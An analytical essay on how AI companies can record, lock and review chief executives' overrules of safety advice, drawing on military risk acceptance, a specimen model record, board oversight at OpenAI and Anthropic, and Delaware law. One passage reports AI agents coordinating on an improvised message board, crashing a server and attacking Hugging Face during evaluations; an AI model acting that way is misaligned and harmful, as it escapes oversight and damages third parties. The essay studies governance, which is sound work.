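The answers to objections need the most care, because a decision-maker can write several pages without addressing the main objection, as Peter Marks did in his memo on Elevidys. If the safety group numbers its objections and the chief executive has to reply under each number, an unanswered objection is easy to see.

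Each reply should also state whether the chief executive disputes the reviewers' facts, or accepts them and thinks the release is worth the risk. Under OpenAI's rules, that difference can determine whether the release is allowed.

### When the reasons were written

An honest memo written before a release will include some considerations that later prove mistaken, because nobody yet knows how the release will turn out. Someone who assembles the reasons afterwards, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, can leave those considerations out, even in good faith.

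A memo dated before the release may still have been written after the decision, as Janet Woodcock's was when she approved eteplirsen. The file should therefore record when the decision-maker first told anyone the decision, and any launch date the company had already promised customers. A director who sees that the promise came first can read the memo more sceptically.

An emergency may leave time for only two or three lines on what the company is doing, why, and at what risk. The chief executive can write a fuller account later, as long as it has its own date and doesn't replace the original note. Good arguments that someone thinks of after the release can be added on the same terms.

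### Who can change the file

The safety group should write the advice, the decision-maker should write the reply, and neither should be able to edit the other's text. If Google had locked the two reviewers' original assessment of Bard, an investigator could compare it with the version that the head of their group edited.

Locking a version means storing a copy that nobody can alter or delete, along with its author and the time it was saved. Any later edit creates a new version and leaves the old one unchanged. This protects the file only if the people who run the storage system can resist pressure from the chief executive. Otherwise, an administrator might replace a document and change its date.

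A company can guard against later changes to the memo with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different string. Before the release, the company can send the string to an outside party without sharing the memo. Anyone who later receives the memo can then repeat the calculation and compare the two strings to confirm that nobody has changed it since.

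A matching hash doesn't prove that the memo was sincere or that it was the only one. A company could write one memo predicting success and another predicting trouble, deposit a hash of each, and later produce only the memo that looked better. The outside party should therefore number the deposits, and the company should have to account for each one.

### How the American military accepts risk

The American military has had a standard on managing hazards in its equipment since 1969. The edition in force, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012. Change 1, published as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), amended it. The Department of the Air Force was still citing 882E in new safety instructions in May 2026.

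In the original 2012 text of the Department of Defense's *System Safety*, engineers rate each hazard by how severe an accident could be and how likely it is. Together, the ratings give a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. A fault that could kill someone is a high risk if it will probably occur at some point in an aircraft's life, a serious risk if it is unlikely but possible, and a medium risk if it is so unlikely that engineers can assume it won't happen.

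The level of risk determines who may accept it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a programme manager can accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to a more senior programme executive, and high risks to the top acquisition official of the service concerned. The right official must accept the risk before the equipment exposes anyone to it, and the programme's lead systems engineer must document that this happened.

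Before an official accepts a serious or high risk, a representative of the users must formally agree. The representative must be at a level equivalent to the official's, so the official can't get agreement from a subordinate. Forbes (2015), in *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems*, explains that this lets the people who operate and maintain the equipment block a risk they find unacceptable, since they, not the officials who bought it, would face the danger.

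*MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012) describes the representative's agreement as a recommendation that the official can still turn down, so both must agree before the risk is accepted. But if the two can't agree on a high risk to aircraft already in service, each commander who uses the aircraft decides whether to ground them or accept the risk.

An AI company could easily copy the sliding scale by sending the largest risks to the board and letting executives accept smaller ones. Copying the users' representative would be harder, because many of the people a dangerous model could harm will never use it. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, the nearest equivalent might be someone the chief executive can't dismiss who represents the hospitals and utilities that attackers would target. If nobody represented them, the record should include that fact.

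Two other features of the military system would be simple to adopt. Officials accept the risk that exists when people first face it, which may be higher than the target for after planned improvements. A chief executive following this rule couldn't count a safeguard that engineers were still testing. OpenAI was still testing some of its fixes when it released Astra. According to Gill, an acceptance also covers only a particular configuration and use. By that standard, retraining a model or offering it to a new group of customers would require a new decision.

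In 2015 the Air Force introduced temporary acceptances for equipment already in service, because a newly discovered high risk would in theory ground a whole fleet until the top official signed. The programme manager has to notify the official and the users' commander within 24 hours, and flying can then continue for a few days unless either of them objects. Before that period ends, the manager has to submit a more detailed request for a longer one. An AI company could use the same arrangement for urgent repairs, but it has two drawbacks. Silence counts as consent, and the Air Force can extend an acceptance for the rest of an aircraft's life if it can't reduce the risk further.

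### What the Osprey records didn't prevent

The records required by MIL-STD-882E show who accepted a risk more clearly than why. Each programme's log must include the hazards, the risk assessments, the safeguards engineers considered and chose, evidence that those safeguards work, and every risk acceptance. The log doesn't have to include dissent or the accepting official's reasons, although the government keeps the documents supporting each acceptance for as long as the system exists.

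Even a good log reduces a risk only if somebody acts on it. The V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft, has had four fatal accidents since 2022, killing 20 service members, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Osprey Aircraft* (2025). Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, testified that the programme had 28 unresolved risk assessments specific to the aircraft, with a median age of about nine years. The Navy's review found that risks already in its database had led to catastrophic outcomes in 5 of 12 serious accidents, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025).

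These 28 risks were still open or under observation, so they aren't evidence that formal acceptance fails. NAVAIR, the Navy command responsible for the aircraft, also maintains that the Osprey is airworthy under established controls. But the programme had recorded the dangers, and for years nobody was clearly responsible for making sure that someone dealt with them. An overrule should therefore have an owner and an expiry date, and the release should stop on that date unless someone makes a new decision to continue it.

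### What METR's sample framework asks for

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary AI company, written mainly to fit the European code of practice and California's SB 53. METR doesn't present it as a set of recommendations. In the template, internal and external teams review a proposed decision and send their conclusions to a body that oversees risk, such as a board committee, so they don't have to go through the chief executive. That body can ask for more tests or safeguards before it decides.

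The template also covers several items in the table above. Its written justification of the risk and description of the decision come from the European code. The company keeps detailed records of its evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years.

The template is weaker on the decision itself. Key decisions appear in a separate list of matters that the company "will track but may not have prepared documentation ready for". A company could follow the template and, in 2036, have every test result from 2026 on file but no finished account of why someone rejected the advice based on those results. The template also doesn't expressly require a reply to each objection.

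### A specimen record

The record below is for an invented model, Heron 3, which is unusually good at finding software flaws.

| Entry | Heron 3, build 3.0.7 |
|---|---|
| Review | Framework 4.1 requires 14 tests. Staff completed all 14 on this build by 26 February. |
| Safety group's advice | Delay six weeks. (1) Monitoring missed 41 of 200 staged attacks. (2) Automated use would let one attacker probe thousands of systems. Four members agree. R. Osei dissents and would release now to vetted customers. Locked 1 March, 16:20. |
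| Authority | Framework 4.1, section 5: the chief executive decides. |
| Receipt | L. Marsh opened the full advice on 1 March at 18:05 and questioned the group on 2 March. |
| Reply to (1) | I accept the figure. A rival's model, on sale since January, found 88 of our 100 planted flaws. Heron found 91. Six weeks would deny attackers little. |
| Reply to (2) | I agree. Only vetted customers get automated use until the new monitoring works. |
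| Risk accepted | Between 5 and 30 extra successful attacks by 16 April, mostly on small organisations (group's estimate). Nobody outside the company spoke for them. |
| Conditions | Staff review flagged sessions daily. We withdraw Heron if extra attacks exceed 30 or misses exceed 25%. |
| Expiry | 16 April. Heron comes off sale unless I decide again on fresh advice. |
| Signed | L. Marsh, chief executive, 2 March, 17:40. |
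| Notice | The board's safety committee received this record and the full advice on 3 March at 09:00. Release: 5 March, 09:00. |

Marsh's first reply can be challenged because finding planted flaws is different from exploiting real ones, and because the rival could have written the same memo about Heron. A director can spot both problems in a few minutes because the record includes the argument and its figures. The dissent was also useful, since Marsh adopted part of Osei's plan.

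### The same release after a shortened review

Suppose the product team ran only nine of the 14 tests, leaving out the staged attacks because they take two weeks. Nobody would learn that the monitoring misses one attack in five, so the safety group would have much less to object to.

| Entry | Heron 3, build 3.0.7 |
|---|---|
| Review | Complete. |
| Safety group's advice | Release. No dissents. |
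| Authority | Framework 4.1, section 5: the chief executive decides. |
| Objections and replies | None. |
| Risk accepted | Low. |
| Conditions and expiry | Standard monitoring. No expiry. |
| Notice | The committee learned on 3 March that the review had raised no concerns. |

This file looks more reassuring than the first one, although the model is the same and the company knows less about it. Everyone who signed it may have acted honestly. The evidence of the bypass is outside the file, in the framework's list of 14 tests and the computer logs, which show that only nine were run.

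The record should never describe testing only as "complete." Someone outside the product team should copy the list of required tests from the framework and match each one to a dated result. If that person works from the testers' report instead, any required test the report omits will also be missing from the record.

A release that skips review may leave no file. The product manager who filed a new model as a minor update would have had no form to fill in. A company can catch such releases only if it lists every release, including those that supposedly needed no review, and records who exempted them and why. With such a list, Mira Murati could have looked up whether OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a model instead of having to ask.

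### Dissent as evidence in a lawsuit

If attackers used Heron to shut down a hospital, the patients' lawyers would show the jury that the safety group had asked for six weeks and Marsh had refused. A company's own lawyers might therefore tell reviewers to write less, or to raise their worst fears only in conversation. This objection is serious because the advice could well be right for that company.

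But a company that avoids formal records still leaves evidence, such as the employees' notes in New Mexico's case against Meta about what Mark Zuckerberg wanted. Its chief executive then has to answer for a decision that other people have described. Marsh's record would hurt the company in court, but it would also show that she had read the warning, restricted the most dangerous use and set a date to reconsider.

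That may not persuade a cautious lawyer. American courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence it had a duty to preserve, but are much less likely to penalise it for never writing something down. A company that voluntarily promises to keep good records therefore puts itself at a disadvantage. A legal requirement on every large developer would mostly remove that disadvantage, but the state laws described earlier don't impose one.

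As a compromise, lawyers might suggest that the safety group address its advice to them so that the company can claim attorney–client privilege. In American law, the privilege generally protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, and a technical report doesn't become privileged just because a lawyer received a copy. Even if the claim succeeded, the company usually couldn't show a court the helpful parts of a privileged discussion and withhold the rest. Lawyers who receive the advice first might also soften it before the chief executive sees it.

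It would be better to keep two documents, with the safety group sending its technical advice straight to the chief executive and the lawyers writing separately about the company's liability. The company could then claim privilege for the legal advice without hiding the safety advice.

### Good records of bad decisions

A complete file can make a reckless decision look sound. MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. Read literally, this definition makes any risk acceptable once that authority signs for it. Directors may also assume that a well-organised record is well reasoned.

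No form can prevent a bad decision, but some entries make one easier to expose. Marsh accepted up to 30 extra attacks and promised to withdraw the model if there were more. If investigators count 60, she can't easily argue that the release went as expected. A chief executive can also bury a serious objection in a 400-page file, so the group's strongest objection belongs on the first page.

A full record is usually better than a partial one because others can find errors in it. Outsiders could spot the mistaken figure in Marks's memo only because he had written it down and the FDA had published it.

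### Secrecy, redaction and outside deposit

Publishing Marsh's whole record would help attackers. They would learn that one attack in five gets past the monitoring, and the full advice might show them which kind of attack does. The company could instead publish a version that gives the decision-maker's name, the safety group's advice to delay by six weeks, the general type of danger and the expiry date. It could withhold the miss rate and the test details until the new monitoring works.

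A company might redact whatever embarrasses it. METR's template requires the company to describe and justify each redaction, keep the original text for five years, and show everything it removed to an independent expert or auditor, who comments on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR notes that Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it let METR and an internal team see the redacted passages of a report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work.

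Keeping a record secret can also endanger the people who most need it. In November 2023, a gearbox failed on an Osprey off Japan, and the aircraft crashed, killing all eight people on board. The Air Current reported that non-public risk assessments showed the Navy command had known for more than a decade about the risk from a type of flaw in the gear metal, but hadn't told operators. Investigators thought such a flaw was probably the root cause. An AI company with a similar secret could privately warn the organisations that attackers are likely to target, even if it told the public nothing.

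Safety officials elsewhere in the organisation also need access to the record. In 2023 the U.S. Air Force instructed one of its centres to keep a database of the high and serious risks that senior officials had accepted, and to let higher-level safety offices view it.

A company could also deposit the full record with an outside party, such as its auditor, which would open it after a serious incident or at the board's request. The company then couldn't rewrite or lose the only copy. But an outside party that held records of several models' weaknesses would attract hackers, and a court could order it to hand over the files. If the company pays the outside party, that party may also hesitate to open a record against the company's wishes.

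Depositing only a hash of the memo avoids the risk of theft, since an attacker can't recover the memo from it. The company still has to keep the original, because the hash can only be used to check whether a document matches it. If a regulator asks for the record and the company can't produce a matching file, the regulator at least knows that somebody has lost, changed or destroyed the original.

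## Whether boards can review an overrule

A record of an overrule is useful only if someone who can reverse the decision reads it in time. At an AI company that usually means the directors, who work part-time and learn most of what they know from the chief executive. To review an overrule in earnest, they need five things:

1. Notice while they can still stop the release, or withdraw the model before it does much harm.
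2. Information that the chief executive hasn't filtered.
3. Enough technical competence to judge an argument about, say, how often monitoring fails.
4. Independence from the chief executive and from the money a release would bring in.
5. A sanction they can afford to use.

A board that has four of the five may still achieve very little. If it had an 80% chance of having each one, independently of the others, its chance of having all five would be about one in three.

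### What OpenAI's directors knew in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board legally controlled the business in these years and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking investors, but it had trouble finding out what the company was doing.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified in Musk v. Altman that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", Khaleej Times reported. Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her account calls for caution. But Helen Toner, another director, has also said she learned of the launch from Twitter. In OpenAI's defence, ChatGPT ran on a model closely related to ones developers could already use, and few people at the company expected it to attract much attention. That may explain why nobody told the directors,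 but it means management alone judged the launch too minor to mention.

According to a 2025 account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors that the safety group had cleared three GPT-4 enhancements when it had cleared only one, and they found out because Toner asked for the documents. He may have been mistaken rather than lying.

Toner could catch the error because a document existed and she knew to ask for it. The directors had no such chance with Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India, because nobody had told them about it. Even a genuine approval may have meant less than it seemed to. Lopatto (2026) reported that Toner, in her deposition, said the safety group's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time and compared making AI models to alchemy.

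By 2023 the directors doubted much of what they heard. Tasha McCauley, a director alongside Toner, testified that the board's structure depended on the company's leaders keeping it informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and also a director, had considered his concerns about Altman for about a year before the board acted, Bloomberg Government reported. He eventually sent the outside directors a 52-page memo, and later testified that most of its screenshots came from Murati. The directors therefore got some of their most important information because two executives bypassed the chief executive.

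David Schizer, the governance expert whom Musk's lawyers hired, said that a nonprofit's board oversees its executives rather than managing the organisation. He considered it unacceptable for a chief executive to give directors incomplete or unreliable information. That would be hard to dispute whatever Musk's lawyers proved. When a lawyer for Microsoft objected that he knew nothing about AI, Schizer replied that he didn't need to in order to assess a board's responsibilities. He could judge whether directors should receive a safety report without knowing about AI, but the directors need to know something about it to judge the report's reasoning.

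OpenAI gives a different account. After Altman's return, the company's new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate. OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. OpenAI didn't publish the full report, so outsiders can't check the summary against the evidence. The summary also doesn't rebut the complaint about information, because directors can't review a release using a chief executive's account that they don't trust.

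### Research on what directors learn from managers

Boards commonly depend on management as much as OpenAI's did, though few fall out with it so openly. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach, in *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), read the minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Managers gave directors only one option on 99% of the issues discussed. Directors disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time and asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues.

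Rare disagreement doesn't prove that the directors were passive, because managers may have dropped proposals they expected the board to reject. But the 99% figure matters for a safety review, because a chief executive who asks directors to approve a release without also presenting the delay the safety group wanted has already made much of the decision.

*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, 2010) studied American companies that had to add outside directors after the rules changed. Financial performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and got worse at those where information was hard to obtain. The study did not measure safety, but the dangers of an unreleased AI model are about as hard to learn about as anything a company does, so replacing insiders with independent directors who don't know the company could weaken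 a board's review.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, saying publicly that he had not been consistently candid with the board but giving no examples. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, many of them with an offer of work at Microsoft. Murati had shared some of the directors' concerns, but she testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

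Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. The directors had lawfully used their strongest power, firing the chief executive, but could not make the decision last.

Part of the reason was that employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and the sale depended on the company surviving. The board's silence also did damage, because employees had no evidence to weigh against what they stood to lose. McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, were calling staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

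Dismissal is a poor deterrent against ordinary misconduct when it could destroy the company, because the chief executive can see that no sensible board would take that risk over two misdescribed features. If dismissal is the only remedy, the directors will let the first misstatement pass, and probably the next few, until they have a long list of grievances and must decide whether to dismiss the chief executive over all of them at once.

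A board could impose a smaller sanction, such as delaying one release by two weeks, withholding part of a bonus, or requiring a second signature on every release for six months. Hundreds of employees would be unlikely to resign over that. The dismissal is only one case, though, and the directors handled it badly. A board with documentation, a successor who wanted the job and a prepared explanation might have succeeded.

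### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI now has a body with a narrower job, the Safety and Security Committee. Senior managers brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and either the committee or the full board can delay a release. Altman left the committee in September 2024. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who at the time directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder named the other members as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

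The committee's powers grew firmer in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. In return it gave them a set of undertakings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists those that matter most for an overrule:

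- The committee remains part of the nonprofit's board and oversees safety in both the development and the release of models.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".
- On safety and security, the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the business's board but can attend its meetings, and receives the information its directors get.

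The committee can halt a release that meets the thresholds and complies fully with OpenAI's own framework. It can do so because it finds the chief executive's reasons inadequate, even if no test is missing and every signature is authorised.

The undertakings depend heavily on one person, Kolter. Fortune (2025) reported that the lengthy California memorandum names only him and the attorney general, Rob Bonta.

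### Two delays and a missed warning

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions. He said that nobody had pushed back. The testimony appears in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring and has no reason to present the committee favourably.

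These are the only publicly known cases of an AI company's board holding back a model. They are good evidence that directors can delay a release without a crisis, which the events of 2023 had left in doubt. Kolter has an interest in showing that his committee works, but he was under oath and other people at OpenAI would know if he was wrong.

He didn't name the models, the reasons or the length of the delays. It also isn't public whether the Safety Advisory Group had advised against either release. If it had, and executives had decided to go ahead, the committee reversed an overrule. If the group had recommended release, the committee was more cautious than the company's own reviewers. Both kinds of intervention are worthwhile, but only the first would show that the committee can overturn the chief executive's decision to overrule a safety review.

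OpenAI's managers were apparently taking advice when they held back GPT-6.1 Astra, since *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to researchers' concerns and doesn't mention the board. The committee may still have influenced the managers, because executives who expect it to object have a reason to hold a model back before it does.

The break-in at Hugging Face that summer is a harder test of what the committee learns. OpenAI's AI agents had been communicating on an improvised internal message board since May 12. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. Hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face.

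Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of whether anyone told the committee about these warnings before the attack. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation. Staff may not have understood what they were seeing, and took a week to realise that OpenAI's models were behind the attack. Even if nobody in the company recognised the events of June 27 and July 4 as warnings, directors could have received the plain facts, and a member with a security background might have asked why the evaluations were running again.

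### Who reviews the reviewers at OpenAI

The committee has more technical knowledge than most boards. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback, joined it in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He published these views before attending a meeting, so he is unlikely to approve everything.

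The committee lacks time more than expertise. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported Kolter's testimony that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them. Without staff, a director who doubts a figure in the chief executive's memo has to ask the chief executive's employees to check it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, but his answer doesn't suggest that the nonprofit was building its own team.

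Independence is weaker than the committee's charter implies. In September, before Christiano joined, the nonprofit had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. Six had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including D'Angelo, whose company is a major OpenAI customer. A customer doesn't necessarily want a rushed release and might be harmed by a dangerous one, but directors who spend most of their OpenAI meetings discussing growth may come to see a delay mainly as a setback.

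OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026, a second director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment would fulfill that promise if he stays off the business's board.

The committee's strongest feature is its power to halt a release, which is far less disruptive than dismissing a chief executive. The nonprofit also appoints the business's directors and can remove them, although Not For Private Gain notes that it isn't the only one with the power to remove them. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its rights, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security" or what would happen if an executive disputed one.

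### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, divides oversight differently. Its directors can overrule the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is one of them. Under the plan Anthropic published in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, gradually gained the right to choose a majority of the directors.

The trustees therefore have less of a financial stake in their company than anyone on OpenAI's committee has in OpenAI, except perhaps Kolter and Christiano. But they also have less direct control over releases. If Amodei overruled the company's reviewers three days before a planned release, the trustees couldn't stop it themselves. They would have to persuade the directors to act or replace some of them, and it would be hard to replace a director in that little time. The regular briefings that Anthropic must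 now give the trust may not come before each release.

Large enough majorities of Anthropic's stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe in case the arrangement goes wrong. But trustees who blocked a very profitable model would have to consider whether the stockholders might respond by changing those powers.

Anthropic's board and its trust are not publicly known to have delayed or reversed a release, but this is only weak evidence that they never have. OpenAI's two delays became public because Musk sued and a lawyer asked a question that revealed them. Anthropic's directors have not faced questioning in a similar trial.

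### What Delaware law requires of directors

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts would decide most disputes about whether their directors fulfilled their duties. Under the business judgment rule, those courts presume that directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest made a legitimate decision, and they won't judge whether it was a good one. Most companies' charters also excuse directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

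Directors can still be liable for failing to oversee the company at all. In the 1996 Caremark case, which followed illegal payments by a health-care company, a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. They breach this duty if they don't try in good faith, or if they have a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. For the next two decades, stockholders almost never won on either ground.

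In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let stockholders proceed with a suit claiming that the directors of Blue Bell Creameries had breached this duty. Three people had died after eating the company's ice cream, which contained listeria, a dangerous bacterium. Managers had received positive tests for years, but the board had no committee on food safety, no rule requiring managers to report such results and no regular time set aside to discuss them. The company argued that it had followed food regulations, but the court said that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that the directors had to try to monitor it themselves.

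In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and relied on managers to raise safety when they saw fit. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Both rulings decided only that the accusations, if true, were serious enough for the cases to go forward, not that the directors were liable.

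For an AI company, preventing a model from helping to kill people is surely mission critical too. Suppose the board's safety committee reads L. Marsh's record on Heron 3, questions her, and allows the release. Attackers then use the model to shut down a hospital. A suit against the directors would probably fail, because they informed themselves and made a choice. Stockholders would have a much better claim if the company had no means of telling directors about overrules, or if the committee had received three reports of failing monitors and knowingly done nothing.

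Under Delaware law, directors also lose the protection of the business judgment rule if they knowingly cause a company to break the law. California's SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, so directors who know this and still approve a release that the framework forbids can't defend the decision as a business risk.

Courts examine reporting systems more readily than decisions to release because the evidence is better. A judge can read the minutes and see whether directors ever discussed listeria. To decide whether a release was wise, the judge would have to settle a question on which experts disagreed, already knowing how the release turned out. Directors who expected to be held liable for every bad outcome would also refuse many risks worth taking. But a board can satisfy much of the law by holding regular meetings at which it learns very little. Delaware law therefore encourages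 boards to get notice and some information, but does much less to make them competent or willing to use a sanction.

### How public benefit status changes the duty

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve its stockholders, but those of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the company's stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. A public benefit corporation's board could therefore more easily defend a decision to give up revenue to delay a dangerous model.

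But the status allows directors to be cautious more than it requires them to be. If directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, a court will accept any balance they strike unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. The people who might be harmed can't sue to enforce the balance. Stockholders can, but in an unlisted company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that would be about $17 billion worth. Once a company's shares trade on an exchange, the threshold falls to at most $2 million worth.

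OpenAI's undertakings go further, because they make the mission the only consideration on safety matters, with no balancing. They also involve the Delaware attorney general, who can act for the public because state law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice described OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". No nonprofit controls Anthropic, so it has no equivalent. However, an attorney general may know little about a particular release and would usually hear about a bad one afterwards.

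### A direct line from the safety group

The easiest remedy is to send the safety group's advice to the board's safety committee and the chief executive at the same time. In 2023 the directors had to rely on Sutskever and Murati choosing to bypass the chief executive. If all adverse advice went to the committee automatically, no reviewer would have to make that choice, and the chief executive couldn't treat sending it as disloyalty.

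The committee should also meet the head of the safety group without executives in the room, as audit committees meet a company's auditors. It could require its own consent before anyone dismisses that person. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose making a board committee on security and safety mandatory at AI start-ups, which would at least ensure that a committee existed to receive the advice.

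Reviewers who know that directors will read their words may write more cautiously or more dramatically. A committee that receives everything may start managing releases itself. Sending it only adverse advice and unresolved disagreements would reduce both problems, but the chief executive would then have more reason to persuade the reviewers to soften their advice before anything reaches the board. The private meetings would help because a director could ask whether the advice had changed and why.

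### Automatic notice and a waiting period

Directors can't use advice to decide about a launch if they read it afterward. A company could require a fixed interval, perhaps five working days, between notice of an overrule and the release. The 48 hours in the Heron 3 record would be enough for directors to read the file and question Marsh, but not to get a second opinion on her comparison with the rival's model.

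The rule for what happens when directors don't respond matters as much as the length of the wait. If silence counts as consent, a busy board will let most overrules through, but if a release needs approval, a few part-time directors can hold up a product by being hard to reach. The choice could depend on whether the company can undo the release. The company could release a model on its own servers after five days unless the committee objected, but publish a model's weights only after a vote in favour. An urgent repair to a model already in use could go out at once, with notice the same day.

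A waiting period would do nothing about a bypass, since it starts only when someone admits that there is an overrule.

### Outside technical advisers

Directors with no staff of their own could rely on outside evaluators. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to admit such evaluators, and GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving them employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. It also calls for continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating concerns. Most individual releases would fall between quarterly reports, so a board reviewing an overrule would depend on the escalation route.

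More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on what they find. The letter also asks companies to let evaluators report where their conclusions differ from those of employees. These reports would be especially useful to directors, who could see whether outsiders shared an objection the chief executive had dismissed.

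OpenAI's pilot with four assessors, announced in November, includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. Apollo has an interest in saying so, as one of the four assessors, but the point is sound. If advisers report only to management, the board still relies on the chief executive's summary of their findings. Advisers would strengthen the board's review if the committee chose them, set their questions and received their answers first.

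### Reviewing past overrules together

Once a year, the committee could compare all the overrules, since each may look reasonable by itself. It would look at the advice, the chief executive's replies and what happened next. Directors might notice that the same argument about a rival's model had been used to justify six releases, or that temporary conditions had expired without anyone checking them.

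A board could also test the estimates against what happened. Suppose a chief executive overrules the safety group ten times in two years and each time puts the chance of a serious incident at 5%. If the estimates are right and the releases are unrelated, the chance of three or more incidents is about 1%. A board that counted three would have good reason to stop trusting the estimates, even if it had found each memo persuasive.

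A clean record would prove much less. If the true chance of an incident were 20% per release, four times the estimate, ten releases would still have an 11% chance of passing without one. Severe harms are likely to be rarer than that, and some take years to appear. Directors would learn more from near misses and unmet release conditions, such as a monitor that missed 30% of attacks rather than the 20% promised in the memo. The committee should also review the releases that the chief executive delayed on the group's advice. Otherwise it would see only the objections the chief executive rejected, and couldn't tell whether the accepted ones were any stronger.
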